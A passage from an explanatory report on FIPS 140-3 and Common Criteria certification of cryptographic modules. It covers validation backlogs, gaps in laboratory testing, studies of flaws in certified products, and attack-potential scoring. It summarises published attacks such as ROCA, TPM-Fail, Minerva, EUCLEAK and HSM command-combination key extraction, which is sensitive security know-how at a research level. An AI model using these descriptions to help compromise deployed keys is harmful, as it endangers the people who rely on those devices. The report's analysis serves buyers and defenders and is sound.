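The programme's backlog shrank after June 2026. Its public list of modules under review had 236 entries on 24 September 2025, according to Lawlor, who estimated that about 15 reviewers were handling them. The list had grown to 295 by 28 June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), one of the database's daily copies. It had fallen to 244 by 24 July, according to another copy, and to 202 by 21 September, according to the index of these copies, sec-certs' *Modules In Process*. NIST's own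 list had 182 entries on 24 November, 38 per cent fewer than in June.

Modules that finished in the first half of the year had spent most of their time waiting. An Intel module for network cards took at least 341 days to go from its first appearance on the list to its final stage in May 2026, and it waited 250 of those days for its review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. A security component from Amazon's cloud servers took 377 days and spent 329 of them waiting, according to its own sec-certs entry.

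Newer submissions seem to get a reviewer within weeks. On 24 November, 12 of the modules that NIST listed by name were waiting for a review to begin, and eight of them had been waiting for four weeks or less. The other four, all SK hynix solid-state drives, had waited between 11 and 15 months. Their delay may have a cause outside NIST, such as an unpaid review fee.

The review still takes months. Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026) reports that SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May. Six months later, it was still in the comment stage. An Entrust module that joined the list on 12 June, according to sec-certs, was also at that stage. The Go library did somewhat better. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) reports that a new version was on the list by 6 May, and certificate 5581, apparently for that version, followed in November. A vendor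 who submits simple software now will probably wait about half a year, or longer if the reviewers find problems.

Lawlor reported in October 2025 that the programme aimed to clear its queue by mid-2026. It seems to have nearly done so, a few months late. One method he mentioned was to review some modules, such as Level 1 software, in less depth by concentrating on selected points. In an earlier attempt to cut the queue, the programme began in June 2024 to issue interim certificates, which were valid for only two years because reviewers had examined the modules less rigorously. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* credited the programme with a much improved queue and expected normal five-year certificates to resume in 2025. Lawlor, however, thought that the interim certificates had not shortened waiting times significantly.

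Laboratory testing comes before any of this and can take longer. On 8 June 2026, 233 modules were under test, and the oldest entries dated from March 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). A family of Cisco wireless access points that entered testing in May 2024 was still on NIST's *IUT List* at the end of September 2026. The IBM 4770 card entered testing in January 2025 and was in review 22 months later. These lists are incomplete because vendors can choose not to appear on them, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*.

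OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, shows the effect on buyers. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025 with new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. The developers had submitted version 3.5.4 for validation by 9 October, according to a press release, HackerNoon's *Lightship Security and the OpenSSL Corporation Submit OpenSSL 3.5.4 for FIPS 140-3* (2025). In the release, the president of the OpenSSL Corporation described the module as complete and said that the certificate would "formalise what is already true". The certificate arrived 13 months later and, according to Hurst, covers version 3.5.9, so the module evidently changed during validation. Anyone obliged to use validated cryptography had to wait 19 months after the release of version 3.5 for OpenSSL's own certified version of the new algorithms.

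### How many modules hold a certificate

Hurst counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3 in December 2026. NIST still advertises more than 1,000 active modules, but that figure probably dates from before 21 September, when the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules since 1995.

Neither total is split by level. Anyone can filter NIST's public database by overall level, but nobody seems to publish a breakdown regularly. Hurst's figures for the new quantum-resistant algorithms give a rough idea of the mix. Of the 23 records that include these algorithms, 17 are for software, which can't exceed Level 2, and six are for HSMs. That sample is small and covers only vendors who adopted the algorithms early, so the proportions in the whole database may differ.

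There are also more certificates than distinct designs. OpenSSL lets other companies obtain a certificate in their own name for its unchanged module, and one Amazon library has two certificates because Amazon ships it in two forms. A flaw in a shared design could therefore affect many certificates.

### What the laboratory does not look for

Schaffer's document describes the laboratory's task as demonstrating conformance. The tester mostly has to verify that a document exists and covers a point, that a path is disconnected, or that a mechanism works. Some physical tests are close to an attack, as when a tester tries to open a case without leaving marks. But the tester doesn't have to look for the easiest way to get the key.

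Suppose an HSM has one command that exports keys in encrypted form and another that decrypts whatever data the operator sends. Both work as the vendor documents, require a login, and use approved algorithms. An operator who feeds the output of the first command to the second may obtain a key in readable form. A Common Criteria evaluator would have reason to try this, but a FIPS 140 tester can complete every step of the testing without noticing it. Researchers have broken validated modules by combining permitted commands.

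Code outside the boundary gets even less attention. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, an earlier essay on Hurst's blog, describes modules that depend on boot loaders, the programs that start a device and check its firmware. Several security policies name a widely used boot loader, U-Boot, without indicating which known flaws the vendor has fixed in its copy. The security company Binarly recently found new flaws in the U-Boot code that handles signed firmware. The errors were in the ordinary code around the signature algorithm, which was sound. Hurst discloses that he advises Binarly, but anyone can check the main point in the public record, since a certificate identifies a boot loader at best by a version name.

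### The attackers the standard has in mind

FIPS 140-3 does not describe an attacker for each level. NIST's only examples of adversaries, given for the standard as a whole, are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. The list is illustrative and does not include foreign intelligence services. The standard also does not state how much time, skill or money these adversaries would have.

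The protections at each level still suggest what surroundings a module suits. Level 1 has no defence against a person who holds the device, so it suits places where other measures keep strangers away. Level 2 depends on the owner checking the seals. Level 3 is for devices that a thief might get hold of and open. FIPS 140-2 described Level 4 modules as useful in physically unprotected places. None of these descriptions corresponds to a particular attack potential. A Level 3 HSM might score 20 or 40 on the European scale for hardware boxes, depending on details that a FIPS 140 laboratory doesn't measure.

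### What "approved mode" leaves out

A module may contain both NIST-approved and unapproved algorithms. Schaffer defines the approved mode as the set of services that use at least one approved algorithm, function or process, plus some basic services that every module needs. The certificate applies only while the module operates in that mode. If a company buys a validated HSM but uses it with an obsolete cipher to support an old payment terminal, the validation does not cover that traffic.

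FIPS 140-3 makes it easier to detect whether a service uses an approved algorithm. According to atsec, every service must now indicate when it does. The calling program still has to read the indication and act on it.

During work on the first draft of FIPS 140-3, a reviewer proposed that validated modules should run only in approved mode, which would have prevented many mistakes. The drafters refused because they expected that vendors would not want a separate production line for the US government, which would leave the government with fewer products at higher prices.

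Some security methods in the approved mode are also untested. The standard lets a vendor affirm that its implementation of a method follows the relevant rules, typically because NIST has no test for it yet. Schaffer requires the vendor to list these methods in the public security policy, so buyers can find them.

### Side channels

Non-invasive security was the main addition in FIPS 140-3, but it has had little effect so far. The international standard requires vendors at every level to document any protection they have built in against side channels. At Levels 3 and 4, a laboratory must also test whether the protection works, using metrics that the standard leaves to an annex. A metric is a prescribed measurement, such as power use during encryption, with a limit for passing.

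NIST replaced that annex with its Special Publication 800-140F, which contained no approved metrics for years after FIPS 140-3 took effect. NIST instructed laboratories to treat side-channel protections under the eleventh area, mitigation of other attacks, until metrics were approved. According to atsec's overview, that area requires a vendor to specify its protections up to Level 3, and testing starts only at Level 4. There seems to be no announcement of approved metrics since. The Go certificate of November 2026 marks non-invasive security as not applicable, but because the module is Level 1 software, this is weak evidence that metrics are still missing.

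An HSM can therefore have a Level 3 certificate even though no laboratory has measured whether its power use reveals the key. Buyers who care about this have to ask the vendor for other evidence, such as a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5 under the smartcard or hardware-box rules, since evaluators working to those rules attempt power-analysis attacks.

The missing metrics are probably those in ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing side-channel protection, which atsec's overview cites as the source of metrics for Levels 3 and 4. For attacks that combine many measurements, the standard uses a statistical comparison. The tester records the device's power use many times while it encrypts one fixed message, and many times while it encrypts random ones. If the two sets of recordings differ by more than chance would explain, the device leaks information about the data it handles.

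This suits FIPS 140 because the tester doesn't need to invent an attack. But in a 2019 paper, the side-channel researchers Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald found serious statistical problems in how the 2016 edition of the standard had adapted the method, and questioned whether detecting leaks can by itself establish that a device is secure. A device may pass because the tester took too few recordings to detect a faint leak that a patient attacker could use, or fail because of a leak that nobody could use to recover a key. ISO and IEC issued a revised edition in 2024.

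An imperfect test is probably better than none for crude leaks, which even a short test would catch. But buyers might read a pass as proof that a module resists attack, although the test measures neither the effort nor the skill an attack needs.

### The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790

ISO and IEC published a third edition of the underlying standard in February 2025. It keeps the four levels and eleven areas but rewords the requirements, adds some and removes others that the editors thought redundant. The two changes most relevant to attackers are that the annex on side-channel metrics now includes ISO/IEC 17825 and that a new annex covers secure development, manufacturing and operation of a module.

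The new edition also defines attestation, in which a module gives an outside party a verifiable record of its hardware, software and settings. This could narrow the gap between the version a laboratory tested and the one a customer is running, if vendors implement it and customers check the records.

It is unclear when this will affect American validations. FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition but adds that the latest edition applies. Schaffer's test requirements, which laboratories follow, specify the 2012 edition and its 2015 corrections. NIST would presumably have to update them before laboratories could test against the new text.

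Even then, the change on side channels would not carry over automatically. NIST's special publications replace the first six annexes, including the one that now lists ISO/IEC 17825, so American laboratories will test for side channels only when NIST approves metrics itself. None of those publications covers the same ground as the new annex on development and manufacturing, so NIST would have to decide whether to adopt it, replace it or leave it out.

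## Attacks that succeeded against certified products

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report in *sec-certs* that about 7 per cent of Common Criteria certificates belong to products with at least one publicly known vulnerability. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to extract product details from more than 10,000 certification documents. They also run a public database called sec-certs.

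The software then looked for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws. It accepted a match if the vendor was the same, the version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89 per cent of them correct.

The matches linked 362 products to 3,114 flaws. The most common kinds were buffer overflows, poor input checks, and leaks of sensitive information. These are also the most common kinds in open-source software, so certified products seem to contain ordinary programming mistakes.

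Researchers and vendors had published about 41 per cent of the flaws before the product received its certificate. Evaluators are supposed to search public sources, so they may have missed these flaws, but the developer may instead have patched the certified version, and certification documents rarely list the patches. In 40 per cent of the cases where a flaw affected a certified product, the flaw became public while the certificate was valid.

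The true share of products with flaws is probably above 7 per cent, because the software found only 684 of the certified products in the catalogue, and many flaws are never listed there. However, the study also counts flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation, which raises the figure.

The study found only two distinct flaws in smartcards, affecting 23 certificates, because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws through this catalogue. The rest of the study's statistics therefore exclude smartcards.

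### Requirements that went with milder flaws

The researchers also tested whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means higher grades went with fewer or milder flaws, and a value near zero means little relation. The table gives their main results, with an asterisk marking those that could easily be due to chance.

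| Requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02* | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03* | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06* | 0.14* |

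Stricter requirements had almost no relation to the number of flaws, but they were associated with less severe ones. The researchers call the relationship with severity strong, though a correlation of 0.35 is modest by most standards and accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in rank.

None of this establishes that stricter evaluation prevents severe flaws. Configuration management, which means tracking the versions of a product's parts, doesn't require anybody to look for vulnerabilities, yet it correlates with severity as strongly as AVA_VAN does. One explanation is that careful developers reach higher grades and also make fewer serious mistakes. The grades also rise together because each EAL bundles many requirements, so the data can't be used to separate their effects.

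The kind of product may matter too. A small device with few functions is easier to certify at a high grade than an operating system, and it has less for attackers to target. Researchers also study some products more closely than others. A better test would compare similar products that differ only in their AVA_VAN grade, but there may be too few of them.

### One chip inside many products

Smartcards are built in layers. One company makes the chip, another writes the operating system and a third writes the application, such as a passport. Each layer can have its own certificate, and evaluators of the upper layers rely on the certificates of the layers below. A flaw in a chip can therefore affect many certified products.

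The group mapped these links in *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). Software searched the documents of 5,394 certified products for the certificate numbers of other products and found 2,712 references. The researchers labelled 400 references by hand and used them to build a model that sorts the rest by whether they point to a reused component or an earlier version of the same product, with about 90 per cent accuracy.

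About 62 per cent of smartcards reuse another certified product, compared with under 3 per cent of products unrelated to smartcards. The most widely reused component was an Infineon chip, on which 77 other products depended directly or indirectly. In November 2023 the ten most reused components were part of 23 per cent of all smartcards with valid certificates. *Enhancing Transparency* (Matyas, 2024) gave a lower figure of 16 per cent from a larger dataset. The group's later journal article, *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025), concludes that at least a tenth of all certified products rely on about a dozen components.

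To estimate how far a flaw would spread, the researchers examined clusters of linked products by hand. In 69 per cent of the 245 references they labelled, the product used the whole component, so a critical flaw in the component would probably affect the product too. They left out the largest cluster because its 707 products were too many to check. A product may also use a flawed chip without using the flawed function.

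The most reused components tend to have higher EALs, which is sensible because a flaw in them would do the most damage. Some national schemes require the oldest certificate in a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. The study found that 1 per cent of Dutch certificates broke this rule, compared with 19 per cent of French and 23 per cent of German ones, although some re-evaluations may have gone unpublished. In an extreme case, a German health-network device received a certificate in June 2023 although it relied on a smartcard whose certificate had been archived almost three years earlier.

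### Flaws that evaluators missed

The chip with 77 dependent products contained the flaw known as ROCA, which Nemec and colleagues published in 2017. An Infineon software library generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. Anyone with the public key, which is meant to be shared, could use the pattern to calculate the private key without access to the device. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common length, would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key less than $100.

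The flaw was within the scope of certification at the highest grade, AVA_VAN.5. Janovsky and colleagues traced it to two German chip certificates from 2012 that covered the RSA library. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) lists both at that grade among Infineon's certificates.

Infineon learned of the flaw months before publication and was supposed to warn the main customers. An Austrian health-service provider sent a notice to EU governments in June 2017, but it named only two card products. Estonia's identity cards used a different Infineon chip with the same library. Estonia did not find out until early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards, and later suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards. The sec-certs tool links 16 Common Criteria certificates directly to the flaw and finds another 119 that refer to those products.

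What the certification bodies did about individual certificates is harder to trace, because the schemes don't publish the reason when a certificate ends early.

TPM-Fail, published by Moghimi and colleagues in 2019, affected trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that store keys and help a computer check the software it starts with. One of them, a chip from STMicroelectronics, held a French Common Criteria certificate from 2018 at EAL4+ and a FIPS 140-2 validation. Its signing time depended slightly on secret data. The researchers recovered a private key by timing fewer than 40,000 signatures, using an ordinary computer and without opening the chip. They used a similar flaw in Intel's TPM to recover a server's key over a network. STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version, which the researchers tested.

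The TPM-Fail paper named one vulnerable Common Criteria certificate. Janovsky and colleagues searched for the chip's name, followed references, and found six certificates that matched the vulnerable firmware versions. A buyer who relied on the paper alone could have wrongly concluded that their chip was safe.

At about the same time, some of the sec-certs researchers found Minerva, a timing flaw of the same kind, in the Athena IDProtect smartcard. The card had a French Common Criteria certificate from 2012 and a FIPS 140-2 validation. An attacker with a card reader and temporary use of the card could recover a key from about 2,100 timed signatures. The cause seems to have been a mistake in combining two certified products. The card used a cryptographic library certified in 2009, whose security target described one set of functions protected against side channels and a faster, unprotected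 set. The card's developer probably chose the fast set by accident. The library's certificate was accurate, but the card's evaluators apparently didn't notice that the card used the wrong functions.

In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson opened and tapped two payment terminals that had industry approval to protect customers' card details and PINs. These were the Dione Xtreme and the Ingenico i3300, mentioned earlier as "evaluated" but never certified. The researchers used cheap parts and, by their account, basic technical skills. An attacker needed a short time alone with a terminal, as a dishonest shop worker might have. Ingenico replied that the method required specialist knowledge and would not work on a large scale. Under the scoring tables, even an attack that is hard to repeat would count against a terminal if its total score were low enough.

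### EUCLEAK and its score

In September 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, published an attack called EUCLEAK on another part of Infineon's library. When the chip signs a message, the time taken by one step of the calculation depends on a secret number. Roche measured this time from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used it to recover the private key. He demonstrated the attack on a Feitian smartcard and on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to online accounts.

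The flawed code had been in Infineon's chips for about 14 years. According to Roche, it went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 (for TPMs) or AVA_VAN.5 (for other chips). The chip and library in the YubiKey had an EAL6+ certificate from 2018. One laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all of the evaluations, which makes their number less reassuring, since a second laboratory might have looked in different places.

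Roche gives unusually full figures for the effort:

- Access: a few minutes of measurements, and less than an hour in total if the attacker can open the device and close it again convincingly.
- Analysis afterwards: about 24 hours, mostly manual work that he expects software could cut to under an hour.
- Equipment: about 10,000 euros, including the computer. He used an oscilloscope that cost another 30,000 euros for the YubiKey but believes that a cheaper one would have been enough.
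- Development: two years, with long pauses.

The attacker usually also needs the victim's password to use a copied login key. The measurements must be repeated for each account. EUCLEAK is much quicker than NinjaLab's 2021 attack on Google's Titan security key, which required about ten hours of access to the device.

The table below shows the attack's scores under version 2 of ENISA's smartcard table, assuming that someone with Roche's instructions needs less skill than Roche did.

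| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | over four months: 6 | up to a day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Number of samples | fewer than 10: 0 | fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | on public sale: 0 | – |
| Subtotal | 14 | 9 |

The total of 23 is in the Enhanced-Basic band, which meets AVA_VAN.3. AVA_VAN.5 requires 31.

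Several of these entries are debatable. The Feitian card served as the practice device because anyone could buy one and Roche could load his own keys onto it. An evaluator could treat it as a sibling product and add 2 points. GCVE's vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) describes the equipment as expensive, but most of it would count as standard under ENISA's price guide. If every doubtful choice lowers the score, the total is 18, which is only Basic. If every choice raises it, with experts in several fields during development, an expert to repeat the attack and several days for each repetition, the total is 30, still one point short of 31. The score would reach 31 only if each repetition also required experts in several fields, which is hard to believe of an attack that comes with instructions.

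The laboratories used earlier versions of the table, so their totals might have differed by a few points. But it's hard to argue that the flaw was only a residual vulnerability. If the evaluators had found this attack and scored it this way, the chips should have failed.

Roche told Infineon, Yubico, Feitian and the French and German certification bodies in April 2024. Both bodies acknowledged the report within days and met him that summer to discuss it. Infineon reported in July that it had a working fix, but Roche knew of no certificate for the fixed library when he published. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released new firmware in May. Keys that customers already owned cannot be updated, so they remain vulnerable. The flaw also affected the YubiHSM 2, Yubico's small HSM, until firmware 2.4.0.

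### Were the techniques new?

Evaluators cannot be blamed for missing an attack that nobody had thought of, and EUCLEAK may have been one. Roche believes that nobody had previously shown a side-channel attack on this form of the calculation, and other researchers wrote in 2020 that it was considered safe.

However, variable timing in a secret calculation has been a known warning sign since Paul Kocher described timing attacks in 1996, long before Infineon had these chips certified. Roche was surprised to find this kind of leak in such a sensitive operation. Infineon's engineers evidently knew that the step needed protection, because they had disguised the secret number with a random one, but the random number was too short. EUCLEAK therefore belongs mainly with the flaws that evaluators missed, although the attack itself took original research.

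TPM-Fail and Minerva were less novel. Both exploited timing, and the mathematics for recovering a full signing key from small leaks dates from about 2001.

Of these attacks, ROCA came closest to using a new technique. It built on a mathematical method from 1996, but Nemec and colleagues had to adapt the method to make the attack practical. Evaluators may also have regarded the library's key generation as a matter of cryptographic design, and Common Criteria does not score weaknesses in algorithms. But the pattern was visible in the keys themselves, so someone testing a large batch for randomness could have noticed a problem without knowing how to exploit it.

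### Attacks outside the certified scope

IBM's 4758, a cryptographic card that banks used to protect PINs, reached Level 4 under FIPS 140-1. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from it without touching its tamper protection. They combined commands that the card's banking software permitted, much as in the HSM example in the previous section. The attack required an insider with a particular permission, one session of about ten minutes with the card, and a few days of computing on a $995 circuit board. The Level 4 validation covered the hardware and its start-up software, but not the banking software that contained the weakness. IBM tightened the access controls in a later version.

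The attackers did not have to break the certified part of the card, so the validation was correct but of little use to a bank worried about attacks by its own staff. Attacks on server memory buses raise the same issue, because processor makers usually exclude them from their security claims.

The evaluations of other products exclude threats that a buyer would expect them to cover. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera with a Norwegian certificate. Under the assumptions in its certification report, attackers can't connect anything to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network interface.

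Vendors can also change a certificate's scope after someone finds a flaw. In July 2024, while Roche was waiting to publish, a new certificate appeared for one of the affected Infineon chips with all the cryptographic libraries removed from its scope. This is a reasonable way to keep the hardware certified while the library is repaired, and it avoids certifying code known to be weak. But a buyer who looks only at the chip's name and grade would not notice that the libraries were no longer covered.

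Janovsky and colleagues found a similar case in which four certificates were archived together after a vulnerability was discovered. New certificates reusing the earlier evaluation results soon followed. A later version of the CombICAO passport software, issued after these new certificates, still cited the compromised components in its certificate but omitted them from its security target. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a clerical error or bad timing.

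Small updates to certified products can go through a lighter process called maintenance. The sec-certs study examined 25 maintenance documents for products found to have flaws after certification. One dealt with a vulnerable feature by changing the manual so that users would leave it switched off. Several others stated that the flaw was outside the certified scope and gave the reasons in a confidential report.

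### Requirements that did not address the attack

A product can also fully meet a requirement and still be easy to attack. FIPS 140-2 used to accept a random number generator whose output anyone who knew its internal key could predict. According to conference slides published by EurOpen, a Czech computing association, the standard never required that key to be secret. In 2018 Shaanan Cohney, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger reviewed the public documents of validated products and found twelve that described a fixed key built into the program. Anyone with a copy of the program could extract it. In a test against one vendor's network gateways, the researchers could decrypt private traffic within seconds of recording it.

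The testers in these cases had done what the standard required. The researchers found the weakness, a fixed key, because the vendors had described it in their public security policies. An evaluator looking for the easiest attack would have had good reason to question that key.

TPM-Fail and Minerva found timing leaks in certified chips. FIPS 140-2 did not require laboratories to test for such leaks, so the chips could pass without anyone measuring the leaks. Common Criteria evaluators of smartcard chips are expected to look for side channels, so under that scheme the same flaws count as evaluation failures.

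Another probable example is the HSM that Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, broke into in 2019. They found programming errors in how the device handled incoming commands. These errors let them take control of it without logging in, copy all its secrets and install altered firmware that would survive an update. An attacker needed specialist skill and a connection to the HSM, but no physical access. The vendor released corrected firmware.

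The researchers did not name the vendor, so outsiders can't confirm which certificate the model held, but HSMs of this kind usually have a FIPS 140 validation at Level 3. FIPS 140 doesn't require testers to search for errors of this kind, and the physical protections of Level 3 don't stop an attack sent as commands.

### The certifiers' case

Defenders of certification can object that this record contains only failures. When a laboratory finds a flaw during an evaluation, the developer normally repairs it before certification, and the public never hears about it. Laboratories may have caught many flaws as serious as EUCLEAK. Janovsky and colleagues also note that developers sometimes add safeguards to pass evaluation, and that the uncertified versions of their products lack these safeguards.

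Researchers' failed attacks are missing from the record too. Roche first looked for a weakness in the main part of the signature calculation and found none. In summer 2023 he closed the project, believing he was done with it, and returned to it the following year. Infineon's chips had therefore resisted a specialist for many months before he broke them. Roche still advises people to keep using affected products rather than switch to ones without a secure chip, and he considers a vulnerable YubiKey safer than no such key.

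A further defence is that no certificate, at any grade, guarantees that a product has no flaws. This is fair in general but works less well for EUCLEAK. The claim at AVA_VAN.5 is specifically that the product resists attackers with High attack potential, and an attack that scores 23 contradicts it.

The argument that evaluations have hidden successes is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because laboratories keep their findings confidential. Certification bodies could publish figures on the flaws found and fixed at each AVA_VAN grade, like those the Government Accountability Office recommended collecting in 2006. Comparing these figures with the flaws that outsiders later found in certified products would give a rough idea of what share of flaws the laboratories catch.

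## Why a score falls over time

A Common Criteria score reflects the effort an attack took when the laboratory calculated the score. Even if the product doesn't change, attacks on it usually get easier as tools become cheaper, researchers publish methods and computers get faster. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina, of the Masaryk University laboratory that builds sec-certs, estimates that about six in ten of the flaws her team matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after certification.

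A product can also become less resistant to attack without any new flaw. An attack that scored just above the threshold, and was therefore listed by the evaluators as a residual vulnerability, may score below it a few years later.

### Cheaper tools, faster computers and published methods

ENISA expects its smartcard tables to need occasional revision because attackers' equipment keeps improving. If refurbished models bring the price of a machine down from 220,000 to 190,000 euros, its rating changes from bespoke to specialised. The attack's total score then drops by 4 points, the full width of the Enhanced-Basic band. Prices may fall slowly, since manufacturers control most of the second-hand market.

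Faster computers reduce the points for time. Suppose an attacker measures part of a chip's key and has to search for the rest, which takes six weeks of computing for each chip. Time then scores 5 for identification and 8 for exploitation, a total of 13. On machines twice as fast, the search takes three weeks and the total is 9. On machines ten times as fast, it takes about four days and the total is 6. The faster machines add no equipment points as long as they still count as standard equipment.

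Publishing an attack mostly affects the points for expertise. Under ENISA's definitions, an expert can implement an attack from a new research paper, while a proficient attacker follows procedures that others have worked out. When a technique from a paper becomes a commercial tool with a manual, the points for expertise can fall from 5 for identification and 4 for exploitation to 2 for each.

ENISA tells laboratories to rate an attack by how hard it is for outsiders. A laboratory that has developed its own procedure for an attack must not lower the score just because its staff now find the attack easy. This is fair to developers, whose scores would otherwise depend on which laboratory they hired. But the score then overstates the effort needed by an intelligence agency or criminal group that has privately developed the same procedure.

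Encryption algorithms can also weaken with age, which Common Criteria scores don't reflect. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems on 2 December 2026 to move sooner to algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency was particularly concerned about the algorithms that check a device's firmware, because they may be hard to replace during the device's lifetime. It warned that buyers who choose hardware without the new algorithms may later have to replace the hardware.

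### When inventing an attack stops earning points

Inventing a new type of attack can take months or years, but afterwards people can use it against many products. ENISA therefore has evaluators count the time and expertise spent creating the technique only until a date that the certification body sets and the EU scheme then harmonises. The work of adapting the technique to a particular chip still counts after that date.

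Evaluators may rate a complex attack program as bespoke equipment while it is beyond the state of the art. If it is unclear whether it still is, the question may go to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, a committee of national authorities.

Suppose specialists in side channels and cryptography spend three months inventing a way to read a key from a chip. They use sensitive design information, about twenty chips and a specialised test bench. Anyone who repeats the attack must be proficient and needs several days, a similar bench and another twenty chips. After the cut-off date, only adapting the technique counts, which takes one expert three weeks. In the last two columns, a company later sells a tool with a manual, which shortens the adaptation to a few days, and the equipment's price then falls below 10,000 euros.

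| Factor (identification / exploitation) | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off | Tool sold with a manual | Equipment under 10,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Expertise | 7 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Number of samples | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Equipment | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
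| Total | 32 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| Highest grade met | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.2 |

The chip is identical in all four columns. The drop from 32 to 28 comes from the cut-off rule alone, so the same chip can pass at AVA_VAN.5 if its evaluation ends the day before the cut-off date and fail if it ends the day after. The later drops come from changes in the market.

With a common date, two laboratories scoring the same attack in the same month should treat its invention alike. However, the rule gives no criterion for choosing the date, such as the publication of a paper or the first sale of a tool. Attackers can use a technique as soon as they learn of it, so any delay between publication and the cut-off makes products look stronger than they are.

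### Expiry and reassessment under Common Criteria

Common Criteria certificates expire, usually after five years. The EU regulation limits EUCC certificates to five years unless the national authority approves a longer period.

During those years, EUCC certificate holders must also monitor information about vulnerabilities in their products, including reports from users and researchers. When they learn of a possible vulnerability, they must analyse its impact, if necessary by calculating the attack potential and comparing it with the AVA_VAN level on the certificate.

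The scheme has a separate procedure, called reassessment, for a product that has not changed but faces new threats. The laboratory that did the original evaluation reuses the results that still apply and concentrates on the vulnerability analysis. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a different scope or a later expiry date. In the example above, the chip should lose its AVA_VAN.5 grade if it is reassessed after the cut-off date.

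Reassessment depends on somebody asking for it. A developer who suspects that a product's score has dropped has little reason to pay for a reassessment that would confirm it, though large customers may insist on a recent one. The certification body can also review a certificate on its own initiative. Using the original laboratory saves money, but it may miss the same flaws again, as one laboratory did with EUCLEAK.

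A device can stay in service after its certificate expires or is withdrawn. Bakhtina points out that a certification document alone doesn't show whether the certificate is still active, so an owner has to check the scheme's public list from time to time.

### FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical

FIPS 140 validations expire after a fixed period, whether or not attacks have become easier. NIST announced a five-year limit in November 2015. When the limit took effect on 1 February 2017, NIST moved all FIPS 140-1 certificates, and any others last validated before February 2012, to a Historical list. According to NIST, a new FIPS 140-3 validation now stays active for five years, or two if it is interim. The first interim validations, from June 2024, would therefore have begun to expire in June 2026 unless their vendors extended them.

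The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the Historical list together, including those NIST had issued recently. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* page dates the move to 21 September 2026 in its text and 22 September in its schedule. NIST's overview of the programme explains that 21 September was the last day on which agencies could choose these modules for new systems, and that the certificates moved after that. NIST published these dates in advance, and Ivezic reported the change on the day it happened.

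Federal agencies can keep using historical modules in existing systems. NIST's *Validated Modules* says agencies can also buy them for those systems, for example to replace a failed HSM with the same model, but should not include them in new systems. The notice displayed with a historical certificate tells agencies not to include the module in new procurements and doesn't mention the exception for existing systems. Agencies may decide whether continued use is an acceptable risk, based on where and how they use the module.

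Agencies must stop using a module altogether if its certificate is revoked, but historical status means only that the certificate is more than five years old or that the programme has moved to a new standard. NIST warns that the documents published with a historical certificate may no longer correctly describe how to use the module in its approved mode.

Some validated modules rely on functions in another validated module. When the other module's certificate expires, the module that relies on it also becomes historical, whatever its own expiry date.

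An HSM that became historical in September did not become easier to break into because its status changed. Its resistance may have declined years earlier or hardly at all, and FIPS 140 has no score that would show which. The deadline still forces vendors to have products tested against newer requirements and gives agencies a reason to replace old equipment.

NIST warned that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules could remain limited for several years, and it advises agencies to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements are available. On 28 November 2026, NIST listed 226 modules under test. They included Yubico's YubiHSM 2, listed since July 2024, and the Primus HSM from the Swiss company Securosys, listed since December 2024.

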